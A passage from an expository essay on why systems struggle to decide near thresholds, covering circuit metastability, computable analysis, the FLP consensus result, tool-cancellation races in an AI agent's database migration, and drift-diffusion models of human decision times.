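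One jump does hardly any harm, because either answer is acceptable near the threshold. Problems arise when a system makes the same decision more than once. If the agent measures again every minute and the rate hovers around 2 percent, it vacillates. If two components compute the answer separately, they can produce a split decision, and a rounding error is enough to cause one. Computers usually store a fraction such as 0.02 in either 64 or 32 bits. Neither format can hold it exactly, and the 32-bit version is about 0.01999999955. Suppose exactly 20,000 of the million records are damaged. The component that deletes the old database uses 64 bits throughout, so the rate equals the threshold and the component deletes the database. The component that routes orders compares the same 64-bit rate with a threshold stored in 32 bits, so the rate is above the threshold and the component keeps sending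 orders to the old database.

### What a computer can settle about a real number

Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues (2018) point out in *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* that much safety-critical software uses rounded numbers, although its programmers usually have exact ones in mind. Computable analysis studies what a computer can do with exact real numbers. Because a real number may have infinitely many digits, the computer never receives the whole number but obtains closer and closer approximations as needed, for example within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8.

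The central theorem of the field is that every computable function on the real numbers is continuous. For a yes-or-no question, this is because a program answers after reading only finitely many approximations of a number, and it would give the same answer for every number that fits them. Its answer for exactly 2 percent would also apply to some rates above and below it, so no program can correctly report, for every rate, whether it is above 2 percent.

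More computing power does not help. Ziegler's *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* shows that the theorem still holds for an imaginary machine that can look up whether any given program ever finishes, which no ordinary computer can work out. The machine lacks information about the number, and a more capable agent reading the same approximations would have no more of it.

A one-sided test is possible. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (Dowek, 2023) describes a program that halts exactly when a number is positive. Applied to the migration, the program takes successive approximations *q* of the rate, each with an error of at most η, and halts as soon as *q* − η is above 2. If each approximation halves η and the true rate is 2.001 percent, the program halts by the eleventh approximation. At 2.000001 percent, it needs at most 21. Making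 the near tie a thousand times closer therefore adds ten approximations, the same logarithmic growth Branicky found for circuits. At 2 percent or below, the program never halts.

Sherman and colleagues show that a program can make discrete decisions about real numbers if its designer relaxes one of two requirements. The program may leave some inputs unanswered, as Dowek's does, or it may give different answers for the same number. *Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces* (2024) describes a way to build the second kind, which is to run two overlapping tests in parallel and take whichever succeeds. In the migration, one test could look for proof that the rate is below 2.1 percent, and the other for proof that it is above 1.9 percent. An approximation with an error of at most 0.0625 is always enough for at least one test to succeed, so the time needed to decide is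 bounded.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 2 percent. An approximation of 2.05 places it between 1.9875 and 2.1125, which proves that it is above 1.9, so the agent stops. An approximation of 1.95 places it between 1.8875 and 2.0125, and the agent continues. Both approximations are accurate enough, so the agent's decision depends on which one it receives.

Branicky's arbiter is also allowed to give either answer in a near tie, but nobody can build it. The program works because it receives a number, 2.05 or 1.95, that something else has already produced. If a sensor produced it, the continuous decision took place in the sensor.

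*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) extends the idea to much harder questions, such as whether a system described by differential equations can become unsafe. The paper's algorithm takes a statement about real numbers, with a bounded range for every variable, and a tolerance δ. It reports either that the statement is true or that a version stricter by δ is false. If the statement is "the rate is below 2 percent" and δ is 0.1, the stricter version is "the rate is below 1.9 percent". When the rate is 1.95 percent, both reports are correct, and the algorithm may give either.

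With this tolerance, an agent that continues only when the algorithm reports "below 2 percent" never continues above 2 percent, although it may stop needlessly at 1.95. The parallel tests, by contrast, may let the agent continue at 2.05 percent. The algorithm also always finishes, whereas no algorithm could answer all such questions without the tolerance. However, the algorithm may not finish by 02:00. With functions such as sine and the exponential, even deciding whether suitable values exist is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

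### Impossibility without continuous quantities

Every difficulty so far has come from a continuous quantity. But *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon* (Anderson and Gouda, 1991) proved that, under very mild restrictions, no arbiter is free of glitches even in a purely discrete model of circuits without a shared clock. This contradicted a long-standing conjecture that the continuous nature of circuits causes the glitches.

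How far the result applies to real circuits depends on the model, since Branicky found other models that allow a perfect arbiter. Függer, Nowak and Schmid (2013) gave another reason for caution in *Unfaithful Glitch Propagation in Existing Binary Circuit Models*, showing that no existing model in which signals are always 0 or 1, but can change at any time, correctly predicts how glitches travel through a circuit.

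A result about agreement between programs matters more for agents. The obvious way to prevent a split decision is to have all the components exchange messages and agree on one answer before any of them acts. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic procedure guarantees agreement if even one participant may crash without warning.

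Each participant, or process, starts with a 0 or a 1, which could stand for "keep the old database" and "delete it". No two processes may decide differently, both decisions must be possible, and at least one process must eventually decide. The network delivers every message exactly once, but a message can take any length of time to arrive. The processes have no clocks for detecting a long silence.

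### Why the processes can stay undecided

The state of the whole system at one moment consists of every process's memory and all undelivered messages. Fischer and colleagues call a state *bivalent* if the system can still reach either decision, depending on what happens next. Otherwise the decision is already settled as 0 or 1, even if no process can detect this yet.

At least one starting state is bivalent. If none were, some starting state would be settled on 0 and another on 1, and changing the starting value of one process at a time would turn the first into the second. As in the walk across the error rates, one of these changes must switch the outcome. If the process whose value changed crashes before it does anything, the others must still decide, and they decide the same way in both starting states because they can't tell them apart. That contradicts the assumption that the two states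 have different outcomes.

The next part of the proof shows that no message can force a decision. When the system is in a bivalent state and a message *m* is waiting for a process *p*, the network may delay *m* while other events happen. Fischer and colleagues prove that with the right delay, the system is still bivalent after *m* arrives.

Suppose instead that delivering *m* always settled the outcome. Because both outcomes are still possible, there would be two states a single step apart in which delivering *m* had opposite results. Delivering it before the step would settle the system on one value, say 0, and delivering it after the step would settle it on 1. There are two cases.

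1. The step belongs to some process other than *p*. Then the order of the step and the delivery makes no difference, so the system could deliver *m*, settle on 0, take the step and find itself settled on 1. That is impossible.
2. The step belongs to *p*. Let *p* fall silent just before it. The others must eventually decide without *p*, which may have crashed. But *p* may only have been slow. When it resumes, it can receive *m* at once, which leads to 0, or take the other step first, which leads to 1. The others have therefore decided while both outcomes were still possible, which is also impossible.

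The network can now serve the processes in turn, delivering each one's oldest message after just enough delay to keep the system bivalent. Every message arrives, but the system never decides. The lecture slides *FLP* stress that no process crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because a process that receives nothing from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is slow. It might wait forever for a message, or decide without one and later find that the other process decided differently.

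The proof has the same structure as Lamport's, though it uses no voltages or distances. Nowak, Schmid and Winkler (2019), in *Topological Characterization of Consensus under General Message Adversaries*, made the connection precise for processes that work in fixed rounds over a network that loses messages. They count two runs of a system as close if some process needs a long time to detect any difference between them. Agreement is possible exactly when the runs that lead to 0 are separated from the runs that lead to 1. Runs that never decide are limits of both kinds, like the donkey midway between the piles. *Topological Characterization of Stabilizing Consensus* (2024) expresses this as a distance between the two kinds of run, which shrinks to zero where agreement is impossible.

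Nowak and colleagues recount an example with two computers that send each other a message in every round. If exactly one of the two messages always gets lost, the computers can agree after one round. The computer that receives nothing knows that its own message got through, so both adopt its value. If both messages sometimes arrive, agreement becomes impossible, even though the network is more reliable, because a computer that receives a message can't tell whether its own message also arrived or was lost.

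### Coin tosses and time limits

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, warns in *Distributed Consensus* against reading the theorem as "distributed consensus is impossible". The theorem rules out a solution to one precisely defined problem under precise assumptions. Fischer and colleagues name two ways around it: requiring a decision only with probability 1, and making realistic assumptions about timing.

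The computer scientist Michael Ben-Or found a procedure of the first kind in 1983, which Brooker explains. With five processes, of which one may crash, each round goes as follows:

1. Every process sends its current value to all and waits for four values.
2. If at least three of them agree, it announces that value. Otherwise it announces that it is unsure.
3. It waits for four announcements. If at least two of them name a value, it decides on that value, and if only one does, it adopts the value for the next round. If none does, it tosses a coin.

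Two processes can't announce different values, since each value would need support from three of the five processes. If all five toss coins, the coins all match one time in sixteen, and when they do, the next round ends in a decision. Brooker simulated 100,000 runs of this case and found that they took surprisingly few rounds, with many finishing after the first round.

However, no number of rounds guarantees agreement. Attiya and Censor proved this for every randomised procedure of this kind in *Lower Bounds for Randomized Consensus under a Weak Adversary*. With *n* processes, of which *f* may crash, the chance that they have not agreed within *k*(*n* − *f*) steps is at least 1/*c*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *c* is a constant. Coin tosses can therefore make a missed deadline very unlikely but not impossible, as extra time does for a circuit.

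Timing assumptions can provide a time limit. If every live process answers within one second, one that stays silent longer must have crashed, and the others can go on without it. This guarantee holds only if the assumption does. If a live process takes 1.2 seconds, the others may agree to keep the old database while the slow one, which already has permission to delete it, does so.

### A late stop and a step that nobody can undo

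A timer ends the agent's deliberation, but the user may still be deciding. Suppose the scheduler takes whatever answer the agent has at 01:59 and starts the deletion at 02:00. If the user sends "stop" a moment before 02:00, the outcome depends on whether the message arrives before the deletion starts.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard that AI applications use to call outside tools, has rules for this race. An application can send a notice to cancel an earlier request, but because of network delays, the notice may arrive after the tool has finished. The standard requires both sides to handle this gracefully. The receiver may also ignore the notice if the request cannot be cancelled, and a deletion probably cannot be cancelled once it has begun.

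A cancellation notice may not stop a tool even if it arrives before the tool has finished. According to *Cancellation*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's software kit for the Ruby programming language, the kit does not forcibly end a running tool, so the tool has to check now and then for a notice. A tool that copies records can check after every batch, but one that deletes a whole database in a single command has no chance to check partway through.

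The cancellation notice can even arrive before the request it cancels. The Model Context Protocol allows for this when the Ruby kit sends the two over separate web connections. The receiver may then ignore the notice, because it refers to a request the receiver has never seen. When the request arrives a moment later, the tool carries it out. The caller's program has already recorded the request as cancelled, as it does whichever message arrives first. If the request were to delete the old database, the decision would be split, with the user's side treating the database as safe while the tool deletes it.

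The Model Context Protocol (2025) has a better mechanism for long-running tasks. A separate cancellation request returns the task's final state, so the sender learns whether the stop came in time. This doesn't undo what the task has already done, but it prevents the two sides from unknowingly acting on different answers about whether the task was stopped.

The operator can also accept stops only until 01:59, a minute before the deletion. A stop may still arrive at almost exactly 01:59, but the scheduler then has a minute to work out whether it counted and tell the user before anything irreversible happens. The user still needs to know how early to send the stop. If messages take at most 0.4 seconds, a stop sent half a second before the cut-off will count. If there is no maximum delay, no sending time guarantees that it will count.

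Some circuit still has to record whether the stop instruction arrived before the cut-off, but it no longer has to do so within a single clock tick. By Branicky's formula, even a microsecond of that minute may be enough.

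## Measurements from circuits that must choose between signals

Chip designers have measured how long circuits take to settle when signals nearly tie, and the times follow the same logarithm as Branicky's bound. For most of the 1960s, few engineers believed such delays occurred.

### A fault that experts did not believe in

In 1963, Charles Molnar was helping to design the LINC, a computer that biologists could connect to their laboratory equipment. He explains in *Metastability Lecture* that one of its instructions skipped the next step of the program if an outside signal was on. It did this by adding an extra 1 to the program counter, which stored the location of the next instruction. If the signal changed just as the counter was advancing, some of the counter's flip-flops could register it as on and others as off. Going from 01111 to 10000, for example, changes all five bits. If only some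 of them changed, the counter held neither number, and the computer went to the wrong place in the program.

The textbook remedy was a *synchronizer*, a circuit that gives an untimed signal extra time to settle before the rest of a chip uses it. The LINC's designers put a flip-flop between the signal and the counter. The flip-flop was supposed to settle on one value, so that every part of the counter would receive the same value one clock tick later. The LINC still lost control occasionally, because the flip-flop sometimes hadn't settled when the tick came.

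Lamport recalls, in a note on his glitch paper with Palais, that designers understood the limit in the 1950s and then forgot it. Catt (1966) warned in *Time Loss Through Gating of Asynchronous Logic Signal Pulses* that combining signals without a shared clock causes logical errors, and that making the errors rarer takes a lot of time and extra hardware. According to *Macromodular Computer Design*, a 1974 report from Washington University in St. Louis, the journal's editor was "quite sure" that the problem did not exist but printed the paper as a short note in case it started a discussion, and nobody responded.

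Journals also turned down at least two early papers on the problem from Molnar's group at Washington University as being of no general interest. Molnar remembers circuit engineers replying "Of course. So what," while system designers insisted that flip-flops hold only zeros and ones. One reviewer argued that, as an expert, they would have heard of the problem if it were so important.

*Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* (Chaney and Molnar, 1973) includes oscilloscope pictures of undecided flip-flops. In some pictures the output hovers between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time, and in others it swings back and forth several times before settling. Earlier pictures of this kind had led to a workshop in April 1972, where engineers reported synchronizer trouble in commercial machines from Honeywell and Digital Equipment Corporation and in the computers that relayed messages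 on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The photographs changed some minds, but in the summer of 1973 the group still met senior people at chip companies who had never heard of the problem.

The group also tested a chip that its manufacturer sold as a synchronizer and advertised as never producing a clipped pulse. It produced clipped pulses when two inputs changed within about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of the critical timing. At a million clock ticks and a hundred requests per second, that would happen about every 17 minutes. Most clipped pulses would be harmless, but one could be strong enough for the chip to mark a request as handled and too weak for the next circuit to detect. This split decision would make the device that sent the request stop working for no apparent reason.

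### How a latch leaves the balance point

A flip-flop contains latches, and a latch is essentially two inverters in a loop. An inverter puts out a high voltage when its input is low, and a low voltage when its input is high. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the loop holds itself with one output, A, high and the other, B, low, or the other way round. At a clock tick, the circuit disconnects the outside signal and closes the loop. If the signal was changing at that moment, A and B may be at almost the same voltage.

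Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, models what happens next. Near the balance point, each inverter works as an amplifier with some gain *g*, and it has to charge a capacitance *C* through a resistance *R*. If *V<sub>A</sub>* and *V<sub>B</sub>* are the two voltages, measured from the balance point, then

*RC* d*V<sub>A</sub>*/d*t* = −*gV<sub>B</sub>* − *V<sub>A</sub>*  and  *RC* d*V<sub>B</sub>*/d*t* = −*gV<sub>A</sub>* − *V<sub>B</sub>*.

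Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the difference *V* = *V<sub>A</sub>* − *V<sub>B</sub>* alone, *RC* d*V*/d*t* = (*g* − 1)*V*. The difference grows in proportion to itself, so

*V*(*t*) = *V*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*t*/τ</sup>, with τ = *RC*/(*g* − 1).

The constant τ (tau) is the time the difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The latch has in effect decided when the difference reaches some voltage *V*<sub>1</sub>, which is about a tenth of a volt in Ginosar's simulation. Growing from a starting difference *V*<sub>0</sub> to *V*<sub>1</sub> takes τ ln(*V*<sub>1</sub>/*V*<sub>0</sub>), which is 11.5τ if *V*<sub>0</sub> is a millionth of a volt and *V*<sub>1</sub> is a tenth of a volt.

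Nobody knows *V*<sub>0</sub> in advance, since it depends on the exact moment of the tick and on electrical noise. A latch is still undecided after a time *t* only if it started with a difference smaller than *V*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) treats all possible starting differences as equally likely. The chance that the latch is still undecided is then e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>, which is about 1 in 22,000 after 10τ and 1 in 485 million after 20τ.

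The Washington University group tested this law on a flip-flop. One pulse generator drove both inputs through separate cables, and an adjustable section of cable set the delay between the two signals. Changing its length by a quarter of a centimetre, which light covers in roughly 10 picoseconds, took the flip-flop from never switching to always switching. A drift of 10 or 20 millivolts in the power supply had the same effect, so a feedback circuit kept the flip-flop at its balance point. Counters recorded how many trials were still undecided at successive times.

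After an initial 16 to 21 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the fraction of undecided trials fell exponentially, down to about one in a hundred million. The time constant was 2.1 nanoseconds for one family of circuits and 1.8 for another. Some commercial flip-flops built from a faster type of gate did not follow this pattern and stayed undecided for seconds. The group advised designers to avoid them.

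An undecided latch can look decided from outside. Ginosar notes that after its signal passes through a few more inverters, the output is almost certainly a clean 0 or 1. But it may change to the other value later than the rest of the chip expects.

### From one latch to a failure rate

The measure that designers use is the mean time between failures, or MTBF. Ginosar's formula for it has five quantities:

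- *T<sub>W</sub>*, the width of the window around each clock tick in which a change of input can make the latch metastable
- *F<sub>C</sub>*, the number of clock ticks per second
- *F<sub>D</sub>*, the number of times per second that the incoming signal changes
- *S*, the time the latch has to settle before another circuit reads it
- τ, the latch's time constant

If the signal's changes are randomly timed, each one lands in a window with probability *T<sub>W</sub>F<sub>C</sub>*, the width of the window divided by the time between ticks. The latch therefore becomes metastable *T<sub>W</sub>F<sub>C</sub>F<sub>D</sub>* times per second. Each time, it is still undecided after *S* with probability e<sup>−*S*/τ</sup>. Multiplying the two gives the number of failures per second, and turning that upside down gives

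MTBF = e<sup>*S*/τ</sup> / (*T<sub>W</sub>F<sub>C</sub>F<sub>D</sub>*).

Ginosar's first example is a fast chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second and whose input signal changes a hundred million times a second. Its window is 20 picoseconds and its τ is 10 picoseconds, so its latch becomes metastable two million times a second. The latch has one clock period to settle, so *S* is 1,000 picoseconds and e<sup>*S*/τ</sup> is e<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup>. Dividing that by two million gives a mean time between failures of 1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> seconds, or about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> years.

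Heat and a low supply voltage can make failures much more frequent. In Ginosar's second example, they raise τ to 100 picoseconds and the window to 200 picoseconds. The signal changes only a thousand times a second, so the latch becomes metastable 200 times a second. But e<sup>*S*/τ</sup> falls to e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000, so the circuit fails every 110 seconds.

The cure is more time. A synchronizer is usually a row of flip-flops, each of which copies the one before it at the next tick, and every flip-flop after the second gives the signal another clock period to settle. On the hot chip, each added period multiplies the MTBF by 22,000:

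| Flip-flops in the row | Time to settle, *S* | MTBF by the formula | Ginosar's round figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 nanosecond | 110 seconds | about a minute |
| 3 | 2 nanoseconds | 28 days | about a month |
| 4 | 3 nanoseconds | 1,700 years | 1,000 years |

Electronic Design gives a similar example for a chip whose clock ticks two billion times a second. A synchronizer with one flip-flop fails every 42 milliseconds, one with two fails every 8 hours, and one with three fails every 621 years. The article warns that a chip with 600 synchronizers that each fail once in 600 years will still have a failure every year.

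These figures are only as accurate as the value of τ used to calculate them. Doubling τ in Ginosar's first example, with everything else unchanged, cuts the MTBF from 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> years to about 80 million years. That is still long enough, but Ginosar reports that manufacturing variations can make τ several times larger than its simulated value, and that very low voltages or extreme temperatures can raise it by several orders of magnitude.

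### Two flip-flops, a handshake and a ruined spacecraft

In the common two-flip-flop synchronizer, the first flip-flop may become metastable, and the second reads it one clock period later. If the incoming signal rises too close to a clock tick, the first flip-flop may catch the change at that tick or at the next one. The rest of the chip receives a clean signal in both cases, apart from one failure per MTBF (mean time between failures), but the signal may come out either one tick later or two. A long wire between the two flip-flops leaves less time for the first to settle, and Ginosar writes that this detail has made quite a few synchronizers fail.

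The synchronizer works only if the sender holds the signal steady until the receiver has captured it. The sender can't time this by counting ticks because the speed of the receiver's clock is unknown, so the two sides use a handshake. The sender puts its data on the wires and raises a request signal. When the request has passed through the receiver's synchronizer, the receiver stores the data and raises an acknowledgement. The sender may change the data or the request signal only after the acknowledgement has passed through its own synchronizer. The round trip takes several ticks on each side, but it requires no assumption about the other side's clock speed.

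Only the request and the acknowledgement go through synchronizers. If a designer synchronizes the data bit by bit instead, some bits may arrive a tick before others, and the receiver then reads a number that the sender never sent. A related rule forbids sending one untimed signal through two synchronizers in parallel, because a change close to the tick may settle as 1 in one and 0 in the other.

Ginosar illustrates this rule with an interplanetary spacecraft, identified only as J. It went through a year of full system tests without a fault. Then it failed in the laboratory, its power supply smoking, and could no longer make its launch date. An outside expert traced the failure to parallel synchronizers that had settled to different values. The conflicting values switched on too many units at once, which overloaded the power supply.

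Longer settling times would not have helped J, since two clean answers can still contradict each other. According to Ginosar, a popular simulation method that replaces each synchronizer with a random delay of one tick more or less would not have helped either. The LINC's counter had failed in the same way, because several flip-flops each sampled the same signal. The rule that one component should make the decision and pass its answer to the other doesn't depend on voltages, so it would also prevent the split decision that a rounding error caused in the migration.

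### Arbiters that take as long as they need

A synchronizer allows the latch a fixed time to settle, which leaves a small risk that it won't settle in time. Other circuits avoid this risk by waiting until the latch settles. A 1966 memo, reprinted in *Macromodular Computer Design*, explains why with the example of a woman who answers whichever of her two doorbells rings first. One Monday the milkman and the postman ring two milliseconds apart, and she can't tell whether one rang first. Tossing a coin when in doubt fails her just as stopping by default failed Lamport's driver, so the memo's solution is for the callers to wait until she has decided.

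In the electrical version, comparators monitor the flip-flop's two outputs, which should be opposites, and the circuit withholds its answer until they differ by a set voltage. The designer sets this voltage far enough from the balance point that the outputs are already moving apart when they reach it. The "settled" signal can therefore come late, but not while the flip-flop could still go either way. *Fourth Class Handout* (Sutherland, 2010) uses a part of this kind, called a mutual exclusion element, to stop data flowing through a clockless chip. In Sutherland's simulations, stopping the flow carelessly produces malformed pulses that could damage the data, and the mutual exclusion element prevents them.

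The 1974 report recommended waiting arbiters for equipment that can pause, because everything that depends on the arbiter's answer has to stop until the answer arrives. It recommended fixed-delay synchronizers for tape drives and disks, which can't reasonably be stopped.

Mitchell's thesis proves that a toy waiting arbiter stays undecided forever with probability zero. The proof relies on the fact that, under the arbiter's equations, a set of states keeps its dimension as time passes. Unlike earlier results, it allows the requests to change while the arbiter is undecided, under certain conditions. The proof covers only the toy arbiter, and the thesis just draws parallels with a widely used design by the engineer Charles Seitz. Proving that an arbiter decides "almost surely", in the words of Mitchell's title, also doesn't give the probability that it decides by a particular deadline, which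 a designer still needs τ to calculate.

### Marino's three impossibilities

Marino's theorem that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability applies to both synchronizers and waiting arbiters. A waiting arbiter's detector isn't guaranteed to give a definite output at any particular clock tick, so a clocked chip that reads the "settled" signal needs a synchronizer for it.

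*On the Unavoidability of Metastable Behavior in Digital Systems* extends the result to a wide range of inputs that occur in practical circuits, so restricting the inputs is of limited help. The extension requires much the same connectedness condition that Lamport and Palais used.

### Computing around an undecided bit

Marino's theorem leaves one option, which is to let the bit stay undecided and keep it from causing errors. Friedrichs and colleagues start from the fact that, in some gates, one input can determine the output regardless of the other. An AND gate with a firm 0 on one input outputs 0 even if the other input's voltage is halfway between 0 and 1, and an OR gate with a firm 1 on one input likewise outputs 1.

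*Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (Bund, Leshem and Medina, 2026) gives the example of a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on input *a* if a select bit *s* is 0 and input *b* if *s* is 1. The usual circuit computes (*a* AND NOT *s*) OR (*b* AND *s*). If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *s* is undecided, the output should be 1 whichever value *s* settles to, but both halves of the formula are undecided, so the output may be too. Adding OR (*a* AND *b*) requires two more gates and fixes this, because the new term is 1 regardless of *s*.

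The way a circuit encodes numbers also affects how uncertain a reading can be. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so a sensor reading on the border between them can leave all three bits undecided, which could mean anything from 0 to 7. In Gray code, neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit. Since 3 is 010 and 4 is 110, a reading on the border leaves only the first bit undecided and still means "3 or 4". Friedrichs and colleagues show that circuits can sort such readings and find the largest or smallest without increasing the uncertainty.

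Their main application is keeping the clocks on a chip in step. Each part of the chip measures how far its clock is from the others, computes a correction and adjusts its own speed. One bit of the measurement may stay undecided throughout. The circuit then turns the correction back into a voltage, and the undecided bit changes the clock's speed only slightly. The circuit doesn't have to wait for the bit to settle, and the guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic. This works because the voltage can vary continuously. A circuit that must either start a deletion or not start it has no intermediate output, so it is safe only when both readings of the undecided bit lead to the same action.

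Bund and colleagues study arbitrary programs, which they represent as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They aim for the *metastable closure*, the most definite output that the input allows. To find it, one replaces the undecided input bits with 0s and 1s in every possible combination and runs the program on each version. Each output bit takes the value that all the runs agree on, or is undecided if they differ.

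No single program can do this for every program and every input. It would have to take any program that answers yes or no, along with an input of *k* undecided bits, and return a firm "yes" exactly when the given program answers "yes" to all 2<sup>*k*</sup> inputs of that length. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine this for programs in general.

The obstacle in this proof comes from programs that may never finish and has little to do with voltages. An agent with a cap on its running time always finishes, so its metastable closure can be computed by brute force, with one run for each way the undecided bits could resolve. Each additional undecided bit doubles the number of runs. For a program that finishes quickly, ten undecided bits mean a manageable 1,024 runs, but if the number of undecided bits is unlimited, the problem is co-NP-complete, and no known method is fast in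 every case. If the time limit can be enormous, even one undecided bit makes the problem exponentially hard. Only two versions of the input need comparing, but a limit written with 40 binary digits allows about a trillion steps, and running the program that long may be unavoidable.

### From latches to agents

The failure-rate formula applies to a digital agent only where its hardware has to compare continuous quantities, which Kinniment (2009), in slides for chip designers, calls "reals like time". One example is the circuit that records whether "stop" came before the cut-off. Waiting a microsecond makes failure there extremely unlikely, because a microsecond is 10,000τ even on Ginosar's hot chip, and an agent with minutes to spare can easily wait that long.

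The formula does not predict how long an agent deliberates. The exponential law follows from the way an amplifier magnifies a small voltage difference, and the Washington University group trusted it only for the circuits in which they had measured it. The flip-flops that hung for seconds show that a τ measured on one chip can be badly wrong for another. A language model given two conflicting instructions may not have a τ, and only measurements of its delays can show whether they fall off exponentially or in some other way.

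The assumption of random timing may also fail. It fits a user who types "stop" at some point in the evening reasonably well, but not a monitoring program that automatically sends "stop" at exactly 02:00, because all the program's messages fall near the one moment when they cause trouble. Someone can also time inputs deliberately to hit such a moment. Ginosar describes a simple way to make a flip-flop metastable repeatedly by driving it with two clocks of slightly different speeds, so that their ticks keep drifting past each other. The advice in the 1974 report to test systems with marginal inputs on purpose also suits agents. A tester who moves the error rate through the threshold in tiny steps will learn more about near ties than J's engineers learned from a year of ordinary running.

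An attacker can search in the same way, but circuits have some protection that programs lack. The Washington University rig held its flip-flops inside the 10-picosecond window, and the chance of a long wait still fell exponentially with time. Aiming for the window made metastability far more frequent but did not make it last longer. In Ginosar's first example, a randomly timed change hits the window one time in fifty, so an attacker who hit it every time would make failures only fifty times as frequent. But if some input makes a program with no randomness run past its deadline without deciding, the same input will do so every time, and anyone who finds it can send it again.

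## Measurements of how long people and language models take to decide

When a traffic light turns yellow, an approaching driver must decide whether to brake or drive on. Lamport calls this perhaps the most common everyday example of his principle, and recalls being unable to decide for a fraction of a second. Psychologists have a standard model of how long such choices take, which also shows how far noise helps in meeting a deadline.

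### Noisy evidence and two boundaries

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the *drift-diffusion model* in 1978. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until one option is ahead by a set margin. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) applies the model to traffic decisions, such as whether to cross or wait.

The balance of the driver's evidence so far, *x*, normally starts at 0. The driver brakes if *x* reaches *a* and drives on if it reaches −*a*. In each short interval d*t*, *x* moves by *v* d*t* plus a random step whose typical size is *s*√d*t*. The drift *v* is the strength of the case for braking, and *s* is the strength of the noise. The boundary *a* represents caution, since a larger *a* makes decisions slower but more accurate. If the driver has a habit of braking, *x* starts above 0.

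For a driver without such a bias, the mean decision time is

(*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²),

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. If the case for braking is strong, the tanh is close to 1 and the mean is about *a*/*v*. If the case is weak, tanh(*av*/*s*²) is close to *av*/*s*² itself, *v* cancels out, and the mean approaches *a*²/*s*².

Without noise, the time would be *a*/*v* however small *v* was. A tie a thousand times closer would then take a thousand times as long, which is much worse than Branicky's idealized button box, where it added only 6.9 time units. At an exact tie, the noiseless driver would never decide. Noise changes this completely, as the case *a* = *s* = 1 shows:

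| Drift, *v* | Mean time without noise | Mean time with noise | Decisions that take longer than 5 | Chance of choosing the favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | about 1 in a trillion | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.024% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.997 | 0.26% | 55% |
| 0 | never decides | 1 | 0.27% | 50% |

An exact tie takes 1 time unit on average, only three times as long as an easy case, but about one in 375 exact ties takes more than five times the average. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) notes that the formula for the whole distribution is an infinite sum. Its first term soon accounts for nearly all of it, so at an exact tie with *a* = *s* = 1, the chance of still being undecided after a time *t* is then about 1.27e<sup>−1.23*t*</sup>. After 10 units it is about six in a million. Noise keeps the average finite, but the chance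 never reaches zero, so there is no limit on how long a single decision can take. The decline is exponential, like the one engineers measured in flip-flops, and has a time constant of 0.81 units.

### Lamport's complaint about the psychologists

Lamport looked into research on reaction times and found a paper about people choosing between two nearly equal alternatives. Its formula for the decision time went to infinity at an exact tie, and the data fitted the formula perfectly. But the author drew a bounded curve through the data and never mentioned the infinity. Lamport also cites a 1980 survey by Vickers, which covers two models where the decision time goes to infinity at a tie, and he objects that its plotted curves don't show this either.

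Under the drift-diffusion model, the psychologists are partly right. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) reports that experiments find longer decision times when the options are alike, but a curve of average times can still level off at a tie, as it does in the table. Lamport is right about individual decisions, which are what matter at a railway crossing. One exact tie in 375 takes five times as long, and a graph of averages does not show it.

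It seems possible to derive a strict time limit from the model. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) argues that the boundaries should shrink towards zero over time, because someone who has thought for a long time without reaching one is probably looking at two options of nearly equal value and has little to gain from more thought. If the boundaries met at zero after three seconds, every decision would be over by then. Experimenters can also impose a limit. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) distinguishes free-response experiments, in which people take as long as they need, from interrogation, in which the experimenter chooses when they answer. The model can always answer at that moment by taking whichever option is ahead.

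Both limits depend on the model's assumption that the last step, crossing a boundary, is instant and all-or-nothing. In a real driver, some physical process in the brain has to register the crossing and move a foot. If that process is continuous, Lamport's proof applies to it. Branicky found the same loophole in models of machines whose switches never stop partway.

If people are continuous devices, no amount of care can guarantee that a person will decide by a deadline. Philosophers have inferred from this that omissions may have an excuse that actions lack. Someone who pushes a swimmer under has decided to do so. A bystander who is still torn between two ways of helping when the swimmer goes under has failed to act, but possibly through indecision that nobody could have completely ruled out.

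In the model, a person who has ten times the average decision time fails to decide in time in only six exact ties per million, so indecision is a poor explanation for most failures to act. A driver who approaches the junction too fast can still be at fault for leaving too little time, even if nobody could have been sure of deciding in the time left.

### People and models on the same close calls

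A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The number of tokens in the chain of thought roughly measures how long the model takes. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) uses this measure to compare six reasoning models with 1,854 adults in the United States.

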